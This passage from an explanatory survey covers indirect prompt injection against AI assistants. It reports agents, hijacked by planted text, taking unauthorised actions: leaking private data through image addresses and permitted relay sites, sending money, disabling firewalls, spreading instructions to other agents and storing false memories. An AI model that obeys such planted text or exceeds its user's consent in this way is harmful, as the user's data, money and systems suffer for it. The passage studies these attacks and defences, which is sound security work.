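Ravia also proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the company determined what Copilot did with information from inside it. Ravia compares the term to "stack overflow", which names one kind of memory corruption. He argues that having a separate name for it helped engineers develop a specific protection, and that AI needs similarly precise categories. Aim Labs has a commercial interest in the idea, since it has developed a product to protect against scope violations.

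Willison sees no need for the term "scope violation". He argues that models have never been able to take account of where text came from, and that EchoLeak is a longer version of leaks already seen in a dozen products. He is right about the cause, and Ravia himself classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection. A scope violation is therefore one result of prompt injection, not a separate class of flaw.

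The term is still useful because it describes something that software could block without judging whether an email is malicious. Information-flow control can do this by labeling data by origin and restricting where it may go. But the definition depends heavily on consent. If the furniture maker's employee asks Copilot to answer a customer's email using the company's price list, an outside email legitimately influences the use of internal data, so a rule that blocked all such influence would also block ordinary work.

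Later attacks support the view that EchoLeak belonged to an older pattern. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a leak from Copilot's enterprise search that the security firm Varonis found. The victim had to click a link to Microsoft's own site, which passed the attacker's instructions to Copilot. Copilot then put private data into the address of a picture. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned pictures in answers into harmless text, but it took effect only after Copilot had finished writing, and the browser had already requested the picture by then. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was a permitted site and relayed it.

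In December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details. One of the attacks again used a picture and Bing. Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the Bing flaw on 15 November, at least 87 days after it was reported. Cato knows of no affected customers.

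Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025. In July of that year, Microsoft wrote that it responds to each report by looking for variants of the same problem. The two later attacks suggest that it missed at least one permitted service that could relay a request.

### Which repairs would have been enough

Reddy and Gujral compare eight repairs in a table. The comparison is theoretical, since they did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments. They expect four of the repairs to stop the zero-click leak:

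- a list of permitted addresses
- a strict policy on what the browser may load
- a picture server that fetches only addresses carrying a valid signature
- human approval

EchoLeak got past a list of permitted sites. Such a list works only if no site on it will forward requests elsewhere. Signed addresses would have to come from the product's own software, because signing whatever address the model wrote would approve an attacker's address too.

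The table also marks as a failure one fix that would probably have worked, which was to make Copilot use only internal sources by default. The stranger's email would then not have been in the context when the employee asked about internal matters. Reddy and Gujral write in their text that EchoLeak "fails by design" under such a rule.

The table below gives a fuller assessment, based on how the attack worked.

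| Repair | Enough to stop the zero-click leak? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A better classifier, or labels on outside text | Not reliably | The attacker can reword the email and try again |
| No outside email in answers about internal matters | Yes | A colleague's hijacked account still counts as internal |
| Removal of outside links and pictures in every notation | Yes, if it happens before display | Other outgoing channels |
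| No automatic loading of pictures whose address the model wrote | Yes | The user may click on a link |
| Removal of the Teams service from the permitted list | Only for that route | Other permitted services may relay requests |
| User approval for each outside request | Yes, if the user refuses | The user may approve without understanding the request |
| Access to fewer files | No | The attacker gets less |

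Stopping automatic picture requests would have turned EchoLeak back into an attack that needs a click. Users would have lost little, since an answer about payment terms rarely needs a picture from an address the model has just written. But this change would block only one route for leaking data, and Copilot has gained others. In the second ReLeak attack, Copilot saved a document with a link containing private data, and the data leaked when one of Microsoft's background services processed the file. In the third, Copilot ran program code that got past its sandbox's network restrictions and sent the data directly.

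Keeping outside email out of the context would have stopped EchoLeak whatever channel it used, and it should stop all three ReLeak attacks if the email comes from outside the company. But it would also limit Copilot much more. The furniture maker's customers and suppliers all write from outside, so Copilot could no longer answer questions about their orders or invoices. Reddy and Gujral suggest a compromise in which Copilot uses outside mail only when the user asks for it, and needs permission to combine it with internal sources. Copilot would also have to keep outside mail separate from the earlier conversation, because EchoLeak could leak that conversation too.

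Microsoft now offers a new filter and a version of the stricter rule. The filter scans email before delivery and quarantines messages that appear to contain prompt injections. It is on by default for customers with a particular security licence, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). Like the classifier that EchoLeak evaded, it depends on detecting malicious messages.

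The stricter rule lets a company stop Copilot from using email sent from outside domains, including messages already in the mailbox. It does not depend on recognising an attack. The rule is off unless an administrator sets it up, according to Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*. It entered public preview in June 2026, and Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) lists general availability for June 2027, two years after the company published its EchoLeak advisory.

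## Other demonstrated compromises: invitations, connected accounts and stored memory

Researchers have taken over many assistants, including Copilot, with text alone. The table lists the main demonstrations by date. Dates marked "Reported" give the month the vendor learned of the flaw, and the others are publication dates.

| Product and demonstration | Date | Input | What triggered processing | Harm shown | Repair |
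|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental email assistants (Morris II) | 2024 | Email | The assistant retrieves the email | The message spreads to other assistants | Not a product on sale |
| Gemini apps and Google Assistant ("Invitation Is All You Need") | Reported February 2025 | Invitation, email or shared file | The user asks about events or mail | Opened windows, streamed video, leaked mail | Confirmations, link checks, better classifiers |
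| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak) | Reported June 2025 | Email | The user asks for research on their mail | Leaked name and address | Fixed in early August 2025 |
| Gemini Enterprise (GeminiJack) | Reported June 2025 | Email, invitation or shared document | An employee runs a routine search | Exposed company mail, calendars and documents | Changes to retrieval |
| ChatGPT connectors (AgentFlayer) | August 2025 | Document | The user uploads it | Leaked keys from Google Drive | None described by the discoverers |
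| OpenClaw, background checks | March 2026 | Posts on a social site | A scheduled check | False advice in later conversations | Partial fix proposed |
| OpenClaw (AgentWorm) | March 2026 | Chat message, web page or add-on | The agent reads a shared chat | The message spreads to other agents | An existing sandbox, if the owner turns it on |
| OpenClaw, altered memory | April 2026 | False entries in the agent's files | A request in a later session | Unauthorised refunds, misdirected data | None that also allows normal updates |
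| OpenClaw, seven channels (LivePI) | May 2026 | Chat, email, files, web pages | A chat message, or a task for the agent | Money transfers, leaked mail, disabled firewall | Rules written for the test |
| Grok web chat | Reported June 2026 | Web page | The user asks for a summary | Leaked prompts and personal details | None by 20 August 2026 |

None of the reports describes harm to a real user. In most cases, the attack worked only after the user asked the assistant for something. The clearest exceptions are OpenClaw's background checks and its handling of chat messages, which happen without a request from the owner.

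### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

Gemini can read out a user's calendar, and other people can add entries to that calendar. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent their own Google accounts invitations with instructions in the titles. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user replies. A colleague or a former friend may count as a known sender, so the known-senders setting stops only strangers.

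The attack began when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini divides its work between a main model and specialised agents for tasks such as managing the calendar, email and home devices. The specialised agents can't start one another and don't share their working context, but the calendar agent returns its answer, including the titles of invitations, to the main model. Instructions injected through a title told the main model to wait for the user's next ordinary remark, such as a thank-you, and then start a different agent. The sender of an invitation could therefore control devices that the calendar agent can't reach.

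Some invitations made the assistant open the windows of an apartment, switch on the boiler or turn on the lights. Others made it delete a calendar event, start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or send the titles of six meetings to an outside server through the phone's browser. Starting other apps this way worked only on Android.

Nassi and colleagues scored 14 possible outcomes with a method they adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The impact of an attack is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The scores cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user interaction. By the paper's description, nearly all the attacks get

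(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". A grid then combines likelihood with impact. Opening the windows was a critical risk and switching on the boiler a high one. Ten of the 14 risks were high or worse, which is 71 percent, although the paper gives 73. The method measures how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone attempts it, so "very likely" here means little more than "feasible with a laptop and an email address".

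The researchers call the attack "1/2-click". It requires the user to ask about meetings or mail, which people do several times a day. Scoring the attack as needing no interaction would raise the average only to 2.67, which is in the same risk band.

With five proposed defences in place, such as isolating agents from each other and asking the user before acting on outside data, the researchers put the average at 7/6 (about 1.17). At that average, the attacks counted as "unlikely" and the worst risks fell to medium. The limit for "unlikely" is 1.2, so one more point on any of the six factors would have made those risks high. The researchers based these scores on their own judgement, not on new attacks.

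Google received the report on 22 February 2025 and deployed fixes before publication. It required confirmation for more sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier for injected instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes. The researchers had recorded the attacks working on Google's live products, though only against their own accounts. Google's statement calls the techniques "theoretical", which understates them unless it means that nobody had been harmed.

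### Mail and files connected to chatbots

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on ChatGPT's connectors, which let it search accounts such as Google Drive and SharePoint. The user uploads a document containing invisible instructions and asks for a summary. ChatGPT instead searches the user's Google Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. It then puts the keys in the web address of a picture, and the keys leak when the browser loads the picture.

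OpenAI had guarded against this by having ChatGPT check each image's address before displaying it, and ChatGPT rejected the first server that Zenity Labs tried. But it accepted images on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where a customer can rent storage and log every request, including any data in the address. EchoLeak had exploited a similar gap in Copilot's list of permitted sites.

The user has to upload the malicious file, so the attack is not really zero-click, although Zenity Labs calls it that because the user does nothing after the upload. Another of the company's demonstrations comes closer to being zero-click. According to The Decoder, manipulated tickets in Jira, a system for tracking tasks and support requests, made the programming tool Cursor reveal API keys. In companies where customers' requests become tickets, an outsider could write the ticket's text.

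Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report. The victim had connected Gmail and asked for research on the day's emails. One email contained instructions to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the mailbox and include them in a URL. The agent opened that URL with its own browsing tool, without asking the user.

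The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, so network monitoring by the user's company could not detect the leak, and blocking images in ChatGPT's answers would not have stopped it. Radware found no fixed list of sites the agent was permitted to visit, only safeguards that worked inconsistently. Radware's early attempts failed because the agent refused, or searched for information about the suspicious address instead of opening it. Radware reports a 100 percent success rate for the final version but does not say how many times it ran the test. OpenAI has described what appears to be the same email and reports that it worked half the time.

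Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it on 3 September. No victims are known, but customers had little chance of noticing a theft. Evidence of one would probably have to come from OpenAI's own records, and Radware's timeline does not include a search of them.

GeminiJack affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, and Vertex AI Search, a Google service for building search tools. An attacker could plant instructions in an email, calendar invitation or shared document. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains that the attack began when an employee ran a routine search. Noma Security, which discovered the flaw, calls it zero-click in the same sense as EchoLeak.

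According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it the same day. Google confirmed it in August, changed how the products retrieve data and separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise. This was a more fundamental repair than adding another filter, because it changed the system that combined strangers' text with company data. Google has since added a check to its platform for building company agents, which compares proposed tool calls with the user's intent, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

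### Grok and the limits of vendors' responsibility

A year after ShadowLeak, xAI's chatbot Grok was vulnerable to a similar attack. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes how the attack begins when a user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains instructions concealed from Grok's filters. Grok then opens a web address that contains the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt the user has typed in the conversation. It does not warn the user or ask for confirmation.

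The report's text mentions only the prompts in the current conversation, although its title refers to "chat histories". These prompts could still be very private, and the demonstration used questions about the user's health. The term "zero-click" is also an overstatement, because the user has to point Grok at the attacker's page. Adversa AI gives no success rate for Grok and reports no real victims.

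Adversa AI told xAI about the flaw on 3 June 2026. Adversa AI says xAI acknowledged the report without giving details or a date for a fix, and did not answer follow-up messages sent on 4 and 10 August. Adversa AI could still reproduce the attack on 19 August and published its findings the next day, without the working instructions. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that Grok was still leaking data when the article was published.

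xAI had played down this kind of flaw before. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher who reported several injection problems in 2024 and answered the company's questions for weeks. xAI closed all the reports as "Informational", a label for findings that a company does not intend to treat as flaws. A company can reasonably decline to treat every manipulated answer as a security flaw, since no current model resists all manipulation. That argument is much weaker once the manipulation sends a user's data to someone else, because xAI controls which addresses Grok may open and what it may put in them.

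Adversa AI also used the concealment method to make Gemini produce content that it normally refuses. It did not report this to Google, whose vulnerability disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The exclusion is sensible in that the user was the attacker in this test and nobody else's data was at risk. But the same method was used to steal data in the Grok attack, so judging reports by the harm they demonstrate may exclude early warnings of more serious attacks. Adversa AI did not demonstrate data theft from Gemini. By August the method worked much less often on Gemini, and Adversa AI could not determine why.

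### One reading that affects later sessions

An instruction in a calendar invitation works only when Gemini retrieves the invitation. Brodt and colleagues point out that it may take effect again whenever the user asks about events, but this is not guaranteed. Deleting the invitation removes the source. Stored memory is harder to clean up, because the assistant may have copied the attacker's text into notes that it reads at the start of every conversation. Nassi and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which Johann Rehberger planted false information in Gemini's "Saved Info".

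OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, keeps such notes in ordinary text files. Its heartbeat feature checks email, messages and news feeds at regular intervals. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the text OpenClaw reads during these checks. The heartbeat runs in the same session as the owner's conversation, so a stranger's text is still in the context when the owner next asks a question. If the agent finds nothing that needs attention, the owner sees no sign that it read anything.

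The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, and posted false claims about software security, investments and academic references. The posts contained no instructions. Within the same session, the false claims misled agents in up to 61 percent of cases, mostly when other accounts seemed to agree with the claims. Routine saving copied false claims into long-term memory at rates of up to 91 percent, and they influenced up to 76 percent of answers in later sessions. Some still carried over into new sessions when the researchers mixed them with many harmless posts.

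Here the agent accepts a false statement as true instead of obeying a command, so strictly speaking this is not prompt injection. A filter that looks for commands would miss it. The owner is also less likely to doubt the claim later. An agent can cite its source when it looks something up on request, but a claim from memory may have lost its source and look like the agent's own knowledge.

The tests used a social site, so they do not show how often a single email would have the same effect. They also used the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. A fix proposed in February deletes background ("heartbeat") checks from the conversation record if they found nothing of interest. Zhang and colleagues argue that the danger remains because the checks and the conversation still share a session.

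Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about harmful actions in *Your Agent, Their Asset*. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with working connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. They first got the agent to save something false, for example that a certain kind of refund was routine. In a separate session, they gave it a request that could lead to harm. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed the harmful action without asking for confirmation. They tested each model on 88 cases and averaged the results over five runs.

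| Model | Nothing altered | False memories | Altered identity and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% |

Most models saved almost any memory the researchers offered, and even Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 87.5 percent. But the researchers sent their prompts through Telegram, the messaging app they used to operate the agent. The results are therefore stronger evidence of what false memories can do once saved than of an outsider's ability to plant them by email.

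Wang and colleagues then told the agent to be careful about changing these files and to wait for the owner's approval. Across the four models, successful malicious changes fell from 87 to 5 percent, but legitimate updates also fell, from 100 percent to between 0.5 and 13.2 percent, depending on the model. They see a basic conflict between keeping an agent safe and letting it learn. The conflict may be milder in practice, since an owner who is present can approve a useful update, but people who must approve every note will probably stop reading them.

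### Messages that spread between assistants

A computer worm copies itself from one victim to the next. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated one that consisted of written instructions to AI assistants, and named it Morris II after a worm from 1988. An email made an assistant include the attacker's instructions in the messages it sent, which passed them to the next assistant. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described the test systems as simplified email assistants in "toy sandboxes", with strong assumptions about how the application worked. The worm also stopped spreading if the email was no longer retrieved. Although the criticism comes from a team presenting its own worm as an advance, Morris II is indeed better evidence that the idea works than that any real email product was at risk.

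Nassi and Cohen returned to the idea in their work on Gemini. They argue that an attacker could use the email leak to collect a victim's contacts and then send them the same attack. They rate this risk as critical, but their paper presents the worm as a possibility and does not show it spreading between accounts.

*AgentWorm* is the closest thing to a replication, although it uses a different method on a different kind of product. It tested unmodified OpenClaw agents in isolated private networks. An attacker's message in a shared chat caused an agent to add the attacker's text to the rules file it reads at every start. The agent then carried out the attacker's task each time it started and passed the text on to other agents in its chats. The agents' owners did not have to do anything.

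The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials with five models, and spread from agent to agent for as many as five steps. Versions that each agent had to copy out tended to weaken, because models paraphrase and small changes eventually broke the instructions. Versions that pointed to a fixed web page avoided this problem. The most successful route, at 82 percent, was for an infected agent to recommend a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace to other agents. The procedure allowed repeated attempts and persuasive follow-up messages, so 63 percent is not the chance that any one message works.

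OpenClaw's existing sandbox stopped the attack completely, but it is optional. *AgentWorm* reports that none of the publicly available configurations examined had turned on the controls needed to break the infection cycle. An adapted attack worked about as well on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework. The study contains no evidence that such a worm has spread among real users' agents.

### Strangers in a group chat

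An always-running agent is often in group chats with people its owner hardly knows. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested attacks on such an agent, OpenClaw, running on a rented server with working test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The attacks were meant to make the agent send money, leak a summary of the inbox, search for wallet details, turn off the firewall or run unknown code. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

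| Channel (number of cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Local document (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Web tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

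The totals depend heavily on how many cases each channel contributed. If half the cases had come from group chats, every model would have scored above 50 percent. The results also come from a single run of each case. An AI model did much of the grading, along with checks of actual effects such as sent emails and transactions.

The group chat attacks were the simplest. A member with no authority over the agent asked it for what they wanted, and it obeyed every time, whichever model it used. This happened because OpenClaw gave messages from group members the same role tag as messages from the owner, whereas the text of an email carried the lower-ranking tag for tool output. A better model can't correct the mislabelling of a stranger as the user, but OpenClaw's developers can, by giving group members their own tag and refusing sensitive requests from anyone but the owner.

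Choices in the surrounding software may also help explain why related products perform so differently. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) compared OpenClaw with five of its variants in more than 1,200 rounds of attack. Overall, attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time against OpenClaw, 16 percent against MaxClaw and 55 percent against QClaw. The attacks ranged from probing the system to stealing data, so these rates don't specifically measure vulnerability to messages from strangers.

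Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence on OpenClaw with GPT-5.3-Codex. It screened incoming text and checked each tool call against fixed rules before the call ran. None of the attacks succeeded, and the rules interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in a separate set of ordinary tasks. But the researchers had written seven of the rules to protect resources their attacks targeted, such as the wallet, and those rules did not cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks.

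## Attempts found outside the laboratory

Researchers staged the attacks on Gemini, ChatGPT and OpenClaw themselves, mostly against their own accounts. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions that other people had planted for AI systems. The addresses came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

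The team compiled and searched for 3,963 phrases typical of known injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Many matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers checked the matches, often in groups that shared the same text and layout, and kept only those that served as instructions to a machine. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, they kept 12,075. These injections appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million, across 285 of nearly 25 million sites.

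The team found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The team searched both specifically for injections, so these results help to describe injections but not to estimate how common they are. The table covers all 15,387 injections, some of which count towards more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Typical instruction | Injections | Sites |
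|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | Return random numbers | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | Do not train on this page | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | Include a certain word in the reply | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task for another | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, site or person | Give only positive reviews | 1,521 | 139 |
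| Steal information | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to steal information targeted the developer's instructions rather than anyone's private data. Much of the rest looks like the work of website owners who don't want AI systems copying their pages. Site operators were responsible for 81 percent of the injections in Common Crawl. Only 220, or 1.8 percent, were in comments and similar user posts, the web's nearest equivalent to a stranger's email.

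Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. The search would miss instructions in unfamiliar wording, in other languages or inside pictures, and pages that show the instruction only to AI visitors. Missing unfamiliar wording is a serious gap, because the most effective attacks resemble ordinary business messages and contain none of the usual phrases. Because the search used a web archive, it also doesn't cover people's mailboxes. The search method also affects the finding that 99 percent of the injections tell the model to replace its task, since many of the search phrases were commands of that kind.

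The researchers then gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections they had found, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. Small models that received plain text followed it most often, in 8 percent of trials, while closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800. Some of the low rates are misleading because models often failed to produce a usable answer on the longer formats. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

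In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google describes searching several editions of Common Crawl for known injection phrases. The team used Gemini to judge the intent of each match and had people check the results. They mostly found pranks, attempts to promote a business, and notices asking AI systems to stay away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data or delete files, but they looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

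The malicious group grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be only a few pages. Eight pages in a million is a very small share, even as a lower bound, though Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers Google's findings and similar ones from the security company Forcepoint, describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. The search covered only the public web. A comparable count from Gmail, which Google also runs, would be far more informative about zero-click attacks.

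### Pages and emails from criminals

The best evidence of criminal use comes from Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Barracuda and Proofpoint, which sell security products. These companies see malicious traffic that outsiders don't, but they also benefit when customers think a threat is urgent.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, draws on telemetry, the data that security products send back to their maker. In December 2025 the team reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways, all meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. A heading in the article calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but the text further down says the team knows of no confirmed success against a working ad checker. Unit 42 rates severity by what the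 attacker wanted, so a hidden line telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent has read it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that Zscaler found against agents that search the web. The attackers pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would find them. In one campaign, they imitated the documentation of a programming library and told coding agents to fix an error by sending $3 to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet for a licence key. In the other, they imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat their page as the authoritative site.

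Zscaler ran its own agent against the pages with 26 models, and four made the payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistook the DeBank copy for a legitimate site when they had no trusted reference to compare it with, but no model did when it could also see the real site. Mascellino mentions no payment by a real victim's agent. Transfers to a cryptocurrency wallet usually leave a public record, so investigators could look for such victims more easily than for people whose email an assistant has leaked.

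The attempt most like the stranger's email at the furniture maker is a phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed in October 2026, described in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). Each email's visible text gave the employee a password-protected attachment and its password. The message also contained hidden text for the assistant, which might then describe the email as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. The email had the same address as sender and recipient and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation.

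The employee still had to open something, so this was not a zero-click attack. The injection was meant to make ordinary phishing more convincing. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false task to its summary, asking the employee to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary could send money to the attacker without reading the email. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

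Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported similar emails, which looked harmless but contained malicious prompts. A month later, *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) described fake password-expiry notices sent to Gmail users. Their hidden text seemed to be aimed at automated security analysis rather than the recipient's assistant.

Criminals can also buy software that writes injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools offered on closed criminal forums in July 2026, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for AI assistants. One produces an invitation that appears in the victim's calendar even if the victim hasn't accepted it, with the instructions presented as a meeting agenda. Another hides a command so deep in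 a PDF's structure that Proofpoint doubts an agent would process it as intended.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) and Cybersecurity Dive both covered these tools in August, but they rely on Proofpoint and so don't independently confirm its account. Proofpoint had not yet seen criminals use hidden instructions regularly or at large scale. Its statement deserves some weight because the company sells email security and would gain from reporting the opposite.

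### From planted text to a victim

A report of an attack "in the wild" may mean that the injected text exists, that an assistant read it, that the assistant followed it, or that someone was harmed. The table classifies the main findings by these four levels.

| Finding | Injected text exists | An assistant read it | The assistant obeyed | Someone was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on public web pages | Yes | Very likely | In 1.6% of tests | Not shown |
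| Scam page aimed at ad reviewers | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Pages aimed at agents' payments | Yes | In tests | 4 of 26 models in tests | Not shown |
| Phishing emails for two readers | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Criminal tools for sale | Samples only | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

"Very likely" in the first row is an inference. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages they had found. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection then. AI systems read so much of the web that they have probably come across many of these pages. The inference is weaker for the phishing emails, because it depends on how many recipients had an assistant that reads their inbox.

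One case seems to reach the third level, though it was not a criminal attack. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported on agents inside corporate networks. Researchers had found unclaimed references in llms.txt files, which websites publish as guidance for AI systems, on 120 domains. Criminals could exploit such references, and an agent that follows outdated or invented documentation may then install malware. The case is evidence that working agents act on outside text, but it doesn't show that the same agents would obey a command hidden in an email, because programmers often want agents to install what the documentation recommends.

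None of these findings documents a person or company that lost data or money because an assistant obeyed a stranger's message.

### What a silent theft would leave behind

The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none, because victims may not notice the theft. Copying data leaves the original in place, and the company's ordinary records would look normal. The mail server would record one more delivered email, and the file system would record an employee's assistant opening files that the employee is allowed to open. If the data leaves from the vendor's servers, as in ShadowLeak, the company's network log may contain no trace of it.

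ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* describes a controlled test in which Barracuda took over a mailbox with an AI assistant attached. Conventional security systems missed the activity because every email came from a genuine, authenticated account. The test did not use prompt injection, but emails sent from a user's account by an assistant hijacked through prompt injection would look just as legitimate.

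To find a theft, an investigator would need the assistant's records of each item retrieved into the context and its sender, each tool call and everything the model put into it, and each outgoing request and its full web address. The software would also have to link these records to the user's question, since any one of them alone would be easy to dismiss. At the furniture maker, the linked records might show that an employee asked about payment terms, that the context included an email from an unknown sender, and that the assistant then requested a web address containing part of a price agreement.

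For a hosted assistant, the vendor controls much of this information. Keeping it also creates a risk, because a complete log contains copies of the private material the assistant has read. Investigators can't rely on the assistant's own account instead, because EchoLeak could stop Copilot from naming the malicious email as a source. The original message may also be missing. The calendar invitation that Proofpoint examined included a command for the agent to delete the instructions after uploading the data.

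A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each theft has a 1 percent chance of being noticed and publicly reported. After 100 thefts, the chance that nobody has reported one is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If each theft had a 50 percent chance of being reported, the chance that ten thefts would all go unreported would be about one in a thousand. The lack of known victims is therefore better evidence against conspicuous attacks, such as those that delete files or take money, than against unnoticed copying of data. Even a conspicuous attack may be misclassified. If an employee pays a false invoice because of a manipulated summary, the company will probably record it as ordinary invoice fraud unless someone examines the hidden text.

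### Why criminals may prefer older methods

There may also be few victims to find. Proofpoint thinks criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Barracuda reported in May 2026 that email attacks were becoming more frequent and more successful, partly because of AI-written deception and phishing kits sold as a service. So far, criminals have benefited more from using AI than from attacking it. Cybersecurity Dive describes one AI service, MessiahGPT, which was advertised on a criminal forum in July 2026 and supposedly writes malware and code that exploits software flaws.

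Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) summarises the cryptocurrency exchange's account of how it lost $6.34 billion in October. The attackers spent months using fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools. The summary does not mention prompt injection.

Google similarly suggests that injection has offered attackers too little reward for the effort. It used to seem exotic and difficult, and even an assistant under an attacker's control often failed to carry out the harmful action. A single fix can also stop an attack on an assistant everywhere. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak for every customer at once, whereas a convincing false invoice works on staff at thousands of companies, whatever software they use. Google expects injection to become more worthwhile as assistants become more capable and criminals use agents to automate their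 own work.

The evidence favours this explanation for crude injections. If they were common in email, companies that scan messages should be finding many of them, and Proofpoint was not. The evidence is much less informative about well-written injections, which the same scanners might miss.

Criminals can also target people and assistants in the same attack. The phishing emails Barracuda described contained a lure for the employee as well as text for the assistant, and the fake documentation site Zscaler described also tried to cheat human programmers. Adding a hidden paragraph to an already planned email takes almost no extra work, so it can be worthwhile even if very few assistants obey it.

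## Filters and trained resistance, and how well they work

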